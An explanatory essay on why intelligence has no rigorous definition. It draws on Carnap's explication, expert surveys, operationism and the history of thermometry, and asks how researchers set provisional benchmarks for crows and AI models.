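# Why intelligence has no rigorous definition, and how researchers set provisional benchmarks for non-human intelligence

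## What a definition of intelligence would have to do

Intelligence is the everyday name for a group of mental abilities, including reasoning, learning, planning and solving unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tested it in people since the early twentieth century, biologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since shortly after the Second World War. Researchers in these fields have proposed many definitions, but none has won general agreement. Anyone comparing a person with an ape or a computer program therefore usually relies on tests whose results researchers accept, for now, as signs of intelligence.

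An eight-year-old who works out how to share a bag of sweets fairly among three friends shows intelligence, in any ordinary sense of the word. A pocket calculator divides faster and more accurately than the child, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. English speakers can make this distinction without a theory of intelligence.

A crow that makes a hook is a harder case. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes a captive female, Betty, that bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical pipe. The researchers then repeated the set-up with a single straight wire each time. One or other of the two birds tested got the food in ten trials, and in nine of those Betty had bent the wire first. This looked like invention, because she had no model to copy and her only earlier practice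 with pliable material was an hour of play with pipe-cleaners a year before. But *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports that 18 wild-caught birds made 85 hooked tools from sticks. Ten of the birds bent their tools, and one did it much as Betty had, by wedging the stick in a hole and pulling the shaft sideways. Betty had grown up in the wild before her capture as a juvenile, so she may have been following a routine natural to her species. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that she also understood what the hook was for.

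The fourth case is a language model that proves theorems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Later that year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added ten more results and stated that the company's system had generated the mathematical arguments. Then in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. A child who did any of this would count as a prodigy. Yet Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of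 intelligence does not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

People who disagree about whether the crow or the model is intelligent may agree on all the facts. Some are judging the result, while others are judging the process behind it or how many other things the animal or program could do. These mostly go together in humans, so people have never had to separate them when using the word "intelligence" in ordinary speech.

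### What rigour would add

A rigorous definition would let someone decide whether a crow is intelligent without relying on a prior opinion about crows. It would have to apply to cases its author never considered, and its terms would have to be exact, or people would argue about the terms instead. Since people speak of more and less intelligence, it should also provide a way to measure intelligence, or at least to rank it.

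Dictionary definitions do not get this far, and were not meant to. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers the Cambridge Dictionary's entry, which begins "the ability to understand and learn well". The crow researchers could not establish whether Betty understood hooks, so the entry does not answer their question. "Learn well" is also a problem because it can mean different things for a person and a machine. Chen makes the same complaint about "memory". An engineer can add memory to a computer or find that its memory is full, but neither remark makes sense about a person. A definition that relied on the word would use one name for two different things.

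Exactness alone is easy to achieve, though. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. Anyone with a stopwatch could apply this definition, but it would have nothing to do with intelligence.

### Carnap's method of replacing a concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out how to balance these demands in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term explication for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves some theory. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) describes two steps. The first clarifies the old concept, the explicandum, often by listing cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly does not. This step has to be informal because nobody can define an inexact concept exactly. The second step introduces the new concept, the explicatum, with explicit rules for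 its use.

Carnap's stock example is fish. The everyday concept works well enough for selling fish, and it once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept Carnap called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. His other example is temperature. People start by sorting things into warm and cold. They can then say that one thing is warmer than another, and with a thermometer they can give its temperature as 25 degrees. The thermometer also lets them distinguish two bowls of water that feel equally warm.

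Carnap judged a new concept by four criteria, all of them matters of degree. The first is similarity: people should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although "considerable differences are permitted". The scientific concept of fish, for example, excludes whales. A definition of intelligence would therefore have to count children as intelligent, but it might overturn some judgments that now seem obvious. The second criterion, exactness, requires rules of use that connect the concept to a wider system of scientific concepts. The third, fruitfulness, requires that the concept can be used to state many general laws. If a definition of intelligence were fruitful, a researcher who knew how intelligent something was could predict how it would do at tasks nobody had yet given it. The last, simplicity, is used to choose between candidates that already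 do well on the other three.

Chen points out that nobody can be sure in advance how fruitful a concept will be. Only later research can establish how many laws it will support, so anyone who proposes a definition of intelligence is partly betting that it will prove fruitful.

Carnap also held that to ask whether an explication is "right or wrong makes no good sense". The old concept is vague, so there is no precise fact for the new one to match, and it makes more sense to ask whether the new concept is more satisfactory than its rivals for the purpose in hand. Recent work on intelligence bears this out. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied criteria close to Carnap's and arrived at "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen took the same approach, reviewed six kinds of definition, and favoured the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit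 from the predictions. Other researchers put exactness first and write formal definitions that do not mention humans. The criteria rule out some definitions, such as running speed, but the person applying them decides how much weight each one gets.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts Peter Strawson's 1963 objection that to replace a concept with a tidier one is "to change the subject". By this argument, someone who asks whether the crow is intelligent learns only whether it satisfies a concept that a scientist constructed. Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear when the vagueness does. His reply works well for fish, where little besides classification depended on the old word. It seems weaker for intelligence, because people who ask whether a machine is intelligent often want to know whether to rely on its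 judgement. A new definition does not answer that unless it is fruitful enough to let them predict how the machine will behave.

"Intelligence" might also cover more than one concept, as Carnap found with "probability". People used that word for both the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the frequency of an event in the long run, and he concluded that no broader concept covered both. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought intelligence was not a single thing. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) describes it as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers had learned to put into computers. On that view, the question "is this machine intelligent?" has no yes-or-no answer.

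### One agreed example

Carnap's first step depends on clear cases, and intelligence has far fewer of them than fish. Zoologists could compare thousands of kinds of fish. If herring have a trait and eels lack it, the trait cannot be essential to being a fish. The only exemplar of intelligence, meaning a case that everyone accepts, is the human being. Humans have bodies, long childhoods, spoken or signed languages and a short-term memory that holds only a handful of items. Nobody can show that any of these is inessential by pointing to an agreed case of intelligence that lacks it. Cases that everyone rejects help a little. The calculator is evidence that fast arithmetic is not enough for intelligence, but it leaves open whether a language is necessary.

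*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates the problem with a parable. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone has seen are seagulls, two philosophers try to define flying. Moving through the air is too broad, because a tossed pebble does that. Staying aloft would include clouds and balloons, and having wings and feathers would include penguins. They give up on a definition and adopt a test: they will certify a machine as flying if they cannot distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen, however long they try. The test correctly rejects pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, because it only detects flight like a Nordic seagull's.

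French was criticizing the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, now known as the Turing test. A machine counts as intelligent if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. French objected that an interrogator can always catch the machine with questions that have little to do with intelligence, such as how plausible "Flugly" sounds as a name for a teddy bear or for a glamorous film star. People answer such questions from a mass of half-conscious associations, and French thought that only something that had lived a human life could match their answers. He made that prediction long before anyone trained programs on enormous quantities of human writing. The parable holds even if that prediction is wrong, because a machine that answered perfectly would be demonstrating its likeness to people, and it would still be unclear how much of that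 likeness is intelligence.

Most people readily rank animals by intelligence, but they may be judging only how much each animal resembles a human, so the rankings don't show that we have examples of intelligence other than ourselves. French puts spiders below sparrows, followed by dogs, monkeys, eight-year-olds and adults, and ranking the same list by likeness to an adult human would give much the same order. McCarthy considered whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on human intelligence and answered "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

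### From the concept to a score

People can still run tests despite this, but it is important to know what the results measure. Intelligence is a concept that nobody can observe directly, so psychologists work with constructs, which are narrower properties they infer from behaviour, such as reasoning ability or short-term memory capacity. A test is a fixed procedure for drawing out that behaviour. For example, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the child repeats it. The score is the resulting number, here the length of the longest string the child repeats correctly.

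Each link in this chain can break while the others hold. McCarthy notes that a child's digit span goes along with other intellectual abilities, perhaps because it reflects how much information the child can work with at once. Even a very limited computer can repeat digits easily. The procedure and scoring are the same for the computer, but its score is no longer evidence about the construct. Psychologists call the soundness of the link between score and construct "construct validity". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, names two ways AI tests can lose it. The tasks may fail to isolate the ability in question, or the data may be contaminated because the system has met the test items before.

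A second distinction is between skill and general ability. Skill is good performance on one kind of task, however the performer acquired it. General ability is whatever lets a performer do well on many tasks, including ones it did not prepare for. In people, skill is decent evidence of general ability, because a girl who becomes a chess grandmaster learned the game with the same mind she uses at school. Skill is not such good evidence in chess programs. McCarthy observed that they reached grandmaster level with only some of the mechanisms a human player uses and made up the difference with computation, many millions of times as much in the case of IBM's Deep Blue. He also regretted the contests, writing that chess could have served researchers as the fruit fly served geneticists, but instead it was as if the geneticists had started breeding flies for races.

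How a system acquired a skill therefore affects the skill's value as evidence. OpenAI emphasized that its Erdős result came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one it had trained specifically for mathematics. This makes the result better evidence of general ability than the same proof from a dedicated theorem-prover would be. Finding out how far that ability extends still requires testing the model on other tasks.

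A machine with general ability at about the human level is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who did not know of the paper, proposed the same term in 2001 or 2002 as the title for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love it but liked the other suggestions less.

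### Bars that prove and bars that rule out

Claims that AGI has arrived, like claims about clever crows, usually rest on a test result that researchers have provisionally agreed to treat as a sign of intelligence or of a level of it. Such agreements can lapse. Betty the crow's wire hook quickly became a textbook example of animal intelligence, but it became much weaker evidence once researchers had seen other crows bending sticks. Rutz and colleagues suggest that the original result would have been stronger if the experimenters had added a simple control, giving Betty a task that needed only a straight wire to see whether she bent it anyway.

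A benchmark can be used to show that something is intelligent or to show that it isn't. The Turing test is supposed to do only the first. French's islanders tell inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing", and McCarthy calls the test one-sided because a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one.

By contrast, failing some other benchmarks counts against a system, but passing them settles little. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In their view, a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. Even if a system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, they want further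 scrutiny before judging in its favour, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

Failing a benchmark is not always good evidence that a system lacks intelligence. Concluding from a failed Turing test that a machine has no intelligence is like concluding that the islanders' helicopter cannot fly. The mistake is subtler with the ten faculties. A crow would do badly on most of them, which would be good evidence that crows lack the breadth of a human adult. It would be poor evidence that they lack intelligence, because Burnell and colleagues drew the list from research on human minds, and they expect that some of what matters in human cognition may not matter in other systems.

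## What experts say when asked to define intelligence

*The Concept of Intelligence in Psychology and Philosophy* (Lanz, 2000) recounts how, in 1921, the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers on mental testing what intelligence was and how group tests could best measure it, and what research should come next. Fourteen experts responded. Lewis Terman of Stanford defined intelligence as the ability to think in abstract terms. For Edward Thorndike of Columbia it was the power to respond well, where a good response is one that fits the facts, and Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity".

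These answers differ in more than wording. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), Colvin found "adaptability to one's environment" too broad a definition of intelligence, because ants, bees and wasps adapt very well but seem to do it almost entirely by instinct. He preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn, which would include an animal that learns only by trial and error. The choice of definition affects what we should conclude about Betty the crow. If bending was natural to her species, she was well adapted, but the hook was not evidence that she could learn.

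Thorndike, writing for the same symposium, doubted that drawing sharp boundaries between intellect and other traits was worth much effort. He guessed that experts who sorted human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and temperament would agree in about ninety per cent of cases, but would very seldom agree if they tried to make the division absolute. He pointed out that even a great scholar's achievement may owe something to eye muscles that make reading enjoyable. Terman warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests on a particular scale, though the psychologist Edwin Boring did almost exactly that two years later.

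In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts the same questions that experts had been asked in 1921. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) reports that learning and adaptation were still prominent in the answers, with a new emphasis on metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. Sternberg and Cynthia Berg also counted how often contributors mentioned each attribute in the two years. The counts correlated at 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. So the experts of 1986 mentioned many of the same attributes as their predecessors, but emphasized them rather differently.

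### Agreement by questionnaire and by signature

Both symposia let the experts answer in their own words. In 1984, Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman instead sent about a thousand specialists a questionnaire that listed possible elements of intelligence, and 661 replied. At least 96 per cent of them ticked each of abstract reasoning, problem solving and the capacity to acquire knowledge. About three-quarters ticked adaptation to one's environment, and only a quarter ticked goal-directedness.

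This looks like much more agreement than the symposia found, but the checklist format probably accounts for some of it. Someone who ticks "problem solving" does not have to say what it is, whether it matters more than memory, or whether something that can do nothing else would be intelligent, so two people with incompatible definitions could tick the same boxes.

The best-known joint definition comes from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement published in *The Wall Street Journal* in December 1994. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, drafted it in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about IQ and American society. The statement defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas,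 and learning quickly and from experience.

Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the statement; 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not answer. Of those who refused, only seven said the statement did not represent the mainstream, while 11 did not know whether it did and 30 had other reasons. The invited researchers could not revise the text and did not know who else had received it. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association who had refused to sign, counted only ten experts on measurement among the signers. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, found that at least 20 signers had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a white supremacist organisation.

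The signatures don't clearly show support for the definition, because signers also endorsed 25 numbered conclusions, several of them about race. The statement defended the claim that average IQ differences between racial groups might be partly genetic, which mainstream science now rejects. A researcher who liked the definition could have refused to sign because of that claim, and a signer might not have cared much about the definition. One signer, John Carroll, later reviewed academic attempts to define intelligence and found no agreement.

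The American Psychological Association responded to the same controversy by appointing a task force of 11 experts under Ulric Neisser, a psychologist at Emory University. They met twice in early 1995 and settled their disputes by discussion. All 11 members supported the resulting report, *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996). They included Thomas Bouchard, who had signed Gottfredson's statement, and Sternberg, who had refused to sign it.

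They could agree partly because they did not adopt a definition. The report begins by listing ways people differ, such as in their ability to understand complex ideas and to learn from experience, and describes concepts of intelligence as attempts to organise these differences. None of the concepts, Neisser and colleagues wrote, "commands universal assent". This did not worry them, because scientific research rarely begins with agreed definitions. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, are more concerned, and expect disagreement over definitions to fragment research and make it harder for psychologists and computer scientists to work together.

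### What AI researchers answer

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey of this kind. It collected complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, many of whom worked on language technology, machine learning or neuroscience. Respondents chose from ten criteria, each with a one-line explanation. Generalization, explained as handling new types of data and situations, came first with 86 per cent, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83 per cent each. Fifty-five per cent chose goal achievement, and 23 per cent chose embodiment, or being situated in a physical environment. The choices did not differ significantly by research field or occupation.

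The respondents agreed much less about what meets the criteria. Only 29 per cent considered the language models of the time intelligent. About 56 per cent of students did, while about 77 per cent of senior researchers disagreed that the models were intelligent. Respondents whose goal was to create intelligent technology were also more likely to consider them intelligent. The survey took place before models produced the theorems described earlier, so the answers concern much weaker systems than those of 2026.

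Højer and colleagues also gave respondents a list of living and artificial things and asked which were intelligent. Nearly everyone chose humans, and every living thing except the amoeba got more votes than any artificial system. Language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Colvin had used ants as an example of adaptation without learning, so at least some of these respondents must define intelligence differently.

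When asked which criteria current systems lacked, 47 per cent of respondents did not tick embodiment, although a chatbot has no body. Perhaps they thought the criterion irrelevant, or were reluctant to say for certain what a system lacks. Either way, an unticked box is poor evidence that a respondent thought the system met the criterion. Another 86 people began the survey but did not finish it, and many of them left after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even researchers interested in intelligence find it hard to specify what they mean. Those who finished were mostly academic volunteers in north-western Europe and North America, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

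An earlier survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked people to rate complete definitions, which is a harder test of agreement than a list of criteria. Wang's definition in terms of adaptation did best among the definitions of machine intelligence. Højer and colleagues also mention a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that found scepticism that neural networks would be enough to match human general intelligence. People can agree on that forecast about a method while meaning quite different things by intelligence.

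### Families of definitions and one chess engine

Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They saw strong similarities and thought that many, suitably interpreted, made the same point in different words. The similarities are real, but the differences matter a lot for machines. A conventional chess engine, which searches enormous numbers of positions and does not learn from its games, is a useful test case for those differences.

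Many of the definitions are about learning. The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that "intelligence means getting better over time". The engine doesn't meet this definition, because it will play its thousandth game no better than its first. Newer engines that train by playing against themselves do get better, at least until their developers stop the training, so a supporter of this definition would have to decide whether past learning counts.

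Definitions based on adaptation usually require coping with something new. Rudolf Pintner, another contributor in 1921, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately "to relatively new situations in life". The chess engine meets new positions in almost every game, but it could not adapt if someone changed how the knight moves. It probably fails this definition too, unless a new position counts as a new situation.

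Terman's definition of intelligence as the "ability to carry on abstract thinking" doesn't clearly settle whether a chess engine is intelligent. Chess is abstract enough, and the engine's search does some of what reasoning does for a human player. But the definition gives no way to tell whether that search is thinking, which is the question it was supposed to answer.

Other definitions focus on solving hard problems, and a chess engine does very well by them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems". The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space, which nearly describes what a chess engine does.

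Legg and Hutter combined the common features of the definitions they collected into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also expressed as a formula. The engine achieves one goal in one environment, so it scores very low. Gignac and Szodorai would require the goals to be novel, and they doubt that success on tasks a system was trained for shows more than achievement or expertise. They also point out that programmers gave the engine its goal of winning. This doesn't matter under Legg and Hutter's definition, but it might under the psychologist James Drever's, which required an animal or person to be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour related to an objective.

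Ten of the AI researchers' 18 definitions mention goals or ends, compared with about five of the psychologists' 35. One possible reason is that an engineer has to specify what a machine should do, while a psychologist testing a child can usually assume that the child is trying to answer the questions.

Prediction is a recent addition to definitions of intelligence. None of the definitions in the collection uses the word, although L. L. Thurstone came close when he described intelligence partly as trial and error in the imagination. Under Chen's prediction-based definition, the chess engine has some intelligence because it wins games by working out its opponent's likely replies, though it can't predict anything outside chess.

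Someone who knows exactly how the engine works could still judge it intelligent or unintelligent, depending on which expert's definition they use. Legg and Hutter are right that the definitions overlap, but they do so mostly when applied to people.

### Neisser's prototype

Neisser had offered an explanation for this in 1979, long before the task force. In "The Concept of Intelligence", he argued that we call people intelligent according to how closely they resemble an imagined ideal person, much as we recognise a chair by its resemblance to typical chairs. The ideal person reasons well, speaks fluently and has good sense about practical matters, among other features, but none of these defines intelligence on its own. An absent-minded mathematician and a shrewd market trader can both be highly intelligent yet have little in common, because they resemble the ideal in different ways. In Neisser's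 view, intelligence is this resemblance rather than a quality inside a person, so it has no essence to find.

This would explain why no list of conditions works, since each expert would pick out some features of the ideal and leave out others. Gignac and Szodorai complain that the 1994 definition and others like it are essentially lists of examples, and they want a more abstract concept that covers all the examples. If Neisser is right, the everyday concept may contain nothing more abstract, although scientists could still invent a replacement.

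Research across cultures supports the idea that people compare others with a local ideal. Sternberg and Kaufman describe studies in which Chewa adults in Zambia stressed social responsibility, cooperativeness and obedience. In Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships. Americans in another study emphasised practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. In San Jose, California, ranking ethnic groups by how closely parents shared teachers' idea of intelligence gave the same order as ranking them by how well their children did at school. Sternberg and Kaufman think the teachers were rewarding children who had grown up with an idea of intelligence like the teachers' own.

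The prototype account may also explain why the concept is hard to apply to anything but people. A crow resembles the ideal person in solving practical problems but not in conversation. A language model converses fluently but has no body and had no childhood. We have no settled way to weigh these similarities against each other. The votes for ants over language models may partly reflect how much weight respondents gave to being alive.

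Neisser's account of how people use the word "intelligence" is convincing, but his conclusion that there is no such quality does not follow. People may well have recognised fish by their resemblance to a typical fish, but zoologists still found a more useful category. Similarly, the features of the ideal intelligent person could in principle have a common cause, even if nobody has it in mind when calling someone intelligent.

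### What counting opinions can settle

Surveys are good evidence of how experts use a word. They can show which abilities experts mention repeatedly, whether psychologists and engineers emphasise different ones, and whether usage changes over time. Even these findings depend on each respondent having a single, coherent idea of intelligence. Højer and colleagues assumed this when designing their survey, but acknowledge that researchers may use the word differently for different things, such as people and machines.

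Neither agreement nor disagreement among experts is good evidence of whether the word "intelligence" names one property. A survey of sailors in 1700 would probably have found wide agreement that whales were fish, and scientists used thermometers for generations while they disagreed about what heat was. The psychologist Arthur Jensen rejected the concept of intelligence because it attracted no consensus and nobody could measure it directly. James Flynn, who studied changes in IQ scores over time, called this a mistake in *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016). He argued that scientific theories need measured concepts so that researchers can check, for example, whether IQ scores predict achievement at school. Researchers can do that with test scores and school results, without agreeing on a definition.

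## Measuring something before it is defined

Psychologists can use a measurement of intelligence as its definition until they find a better one. Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) started from what testers had already observed. People's scores differ widely, but hardly anyone's score changes much when they repeat a test. A different test produces roughly the same differences between people. Children improve until they are about fourteen, but keep much the same rank among others of their age. Boring concluded that psychologists should begin by defining intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test, or "what the tests test".

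Boring meant the phrase as a starting point, though it sounds flippant. He called the definition narrow, expected further observation to extend it, and wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". He compared tested intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and special skills to the machines that use the power. Some competent army surgeons had scored badly on the tests. This didn't trouble Boring, who supposed they had taken longer to learn their profession.

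The journalist Walter Lippmann had just published a series of articles attacking the tests. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) wrote that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. But people had learned to isolate length and weight wherever they found them, in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, and they had not learned to do this with intelligence. This difference matters even more when testing crows and computers than it did when testing soldiers.

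The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman reached a position like Boring's through his laboratory work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. These broke every existing gauge, so he had to keep devising new ones and working out what their readings meant. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". We measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing light's round trip. Bridgman thought these were, strictly, two concepts of length. He allowed scientists to use one name for both, only as a practical convenience, if the methods agreed wherever both would work.

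This doctrine, which Boring seems to have named "operationism", does little harm in the testing of people. The same person can take two intelligence tests, and the scores mostly agree, so Bridgman's rule lets psychologists use one name for what the tests measure. A rat running a maze and a language model answering exam questions have no such test overlap. By Bridgman's rule, their scores measure two properties with the same name, and it makes no sense to ask whether the rat or the model is more intelligent.

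Boring noticed part of this problem. He would not accept a maze as an intelligence test for animals unless it correlated with existing intelligence tests. People can learn mazes too, so psychologists could look for that correlation, but only in people. AI researchers ended up with a similar problem without adopting the doctrine. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), the field began with no agreed definition, so researchers equated intelligence with particular capabilities such as problem solving or language use. Each research programme then judged its progress largely by its own standards.

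Operationism also makes it impossible for a test to be wrong. If an IQ test defines intelligence, then a program with a copy of the answer key is as intelligent as its score indicates. Anyone who objects that the program cheated is using a wider concept of intelligence, which an operationist has to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the point that a method of measurement is automatically valid if it supplies the whole meaning of the concept. Carl Hempel argued that having a separate concept for every method would fragment science. Few general laws could connect such concepts, so they would do badly on Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness.

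Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his statement went too far when taken out of context. Psychologists kept a milder version of it. Edward Tolman, who studied problem solving in rats, measured hunger by the time since the last feeding, but he never thought hunger was just a number of hours.

### How physicists came to trust thermometers

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, explained in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how people learned to measure temperature well without first knowing what it was. His account is a strong argument that measurement can come before definition.

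Early thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, so that different workshops could mark their instruments the same way. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman used his own standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book of the same name, lists candidates including the greatest summer heat, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, blood heat (Isaac Newton's choice), and the hottest water in which someone could bear to hold a hand still.

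Boiling water was a better choice, but its temperature also varies with air pressure and with the vessel. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and at 100°C in metal. Jean-André De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to remove the dissolved air, and the water then did not boil until 112°C. The steam above boiling water stays much closer to 100°C, so physicists used that instead. Around 1880 John Aitken found that steam can cool below this point without condensing if the air is free of dust, which meant the steam point had seemed fixed partly because the air on earth is nearly always dusty.

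Even with two good fixed points, thermometer makers could not be sure of the temperatures between them. A maker who marks 0 and 100 on a tube and divides the gap into equal parts assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Chang gives figures for thermometers that all agreed at 0 and 100, but when the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. Finding out which was right required plotting each liquid's expansion against the true temperature, which nobody could know without a thermometer they already trusted. A theory of heat might predict the expansion, but physicists needed thermometers to test the theory. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls being completely stuck at this point.

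De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the mixture's temperature. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each extra degree, which John Dalton and others denied.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress on the more modest question of whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers did not. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in ordinary glass read 354 and mercury in a type of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers, which Regnault read by the pressure of the air inside, agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340, even when he filled them with air of different densities. The test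 required no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing cannot have two temperatures at once.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, then use what they learn from it to correct it. The first standard for temperature was the feeling of warmth. People noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when things felt warmer, and trusted the tube because it agreed with their hands. But a person who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, will feel cold in one hand and warmth in the other, while the tube gives a single reading. So people came to trust the tube over their hands, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with their hands.

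Iteration doesn't always work. Chang regards alchemy as a glorious dead end, which produced wonderful things but never gold or eternal life.

### What could serve as boiling water

Psychologists have already faced this problem with human intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and try to find out what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

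Age gave the testers something like fixed points. A mental age of ten meant doing as well as a typical ten-year-old, and ten-year-olds were easy to find. These points also needed correction. Psychologists had put the average adult's mental age at about sixteen, but mass testing in the American army during the First World War lowered the estimate to about fourteen.

Fixed points are harder to find for anything that isn't human. A frozen copy of a language model would be a very stable reference, because anyone with the file could run it again. But stability alone did not make the Paris Observatory's cellars useful. People could also feel that the cellars were warmer than ice and cooler than a summer's day, so they could put these temperatures in order before they had a thermometer. We have no shared sense that a language model is more intelligent than a crow or less intelligent than a ten-year-old.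 The AI researchers who ranked ants above language models were attempting such an ordering, and many people would reverse it.

Because humans are the only agreed example of intelligence, we also cannot tell how much a test's success depends on the people who take it. If Regnault had owned only one kind of glass, his mercury thermometers would probably have agreed with one another, and he might never have learned that the glass was affecting the readings. Intelligence tests agree with one another in humans, but humans have the same kind of brain and, usually, some kind of upbringing. A second undisputed case of intelligence, with a different brain and history, would let psychologists check which tests still agreed.

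Even without fixed points, researchers can apply Regnault's method to machines by checking whether two tests made to the same recipe give the same result for the same system. This would eliminate some bad tests, but more than one kind might remain, since two kinds of test could each be consistent and still disagree with each other. A machine also may not have a single level of intelligence in the way that a cup of tea has a single temperature at a given time. Nguyen describes AI systems that could solve research-level mathematics problems but also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. If different kinds of test never converge for machines, it may have been a mistake to start from the word "intelligence".

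### Whether a maths test measures reasoning

Psychologists disagree about what gives a test construct validity, and the disagreement matters for AI benchmarks. One example is GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems with short answers. A program marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe GSM8K's target as "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

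Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging whether a test measures a construct by checking the predictions that follow from that claim. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester says the test measures proneness to anxiety, the scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and with how badly a student thinks after painful electric shocks. The scores should have little to do with social class or career plans, or the test might be measuring academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network.

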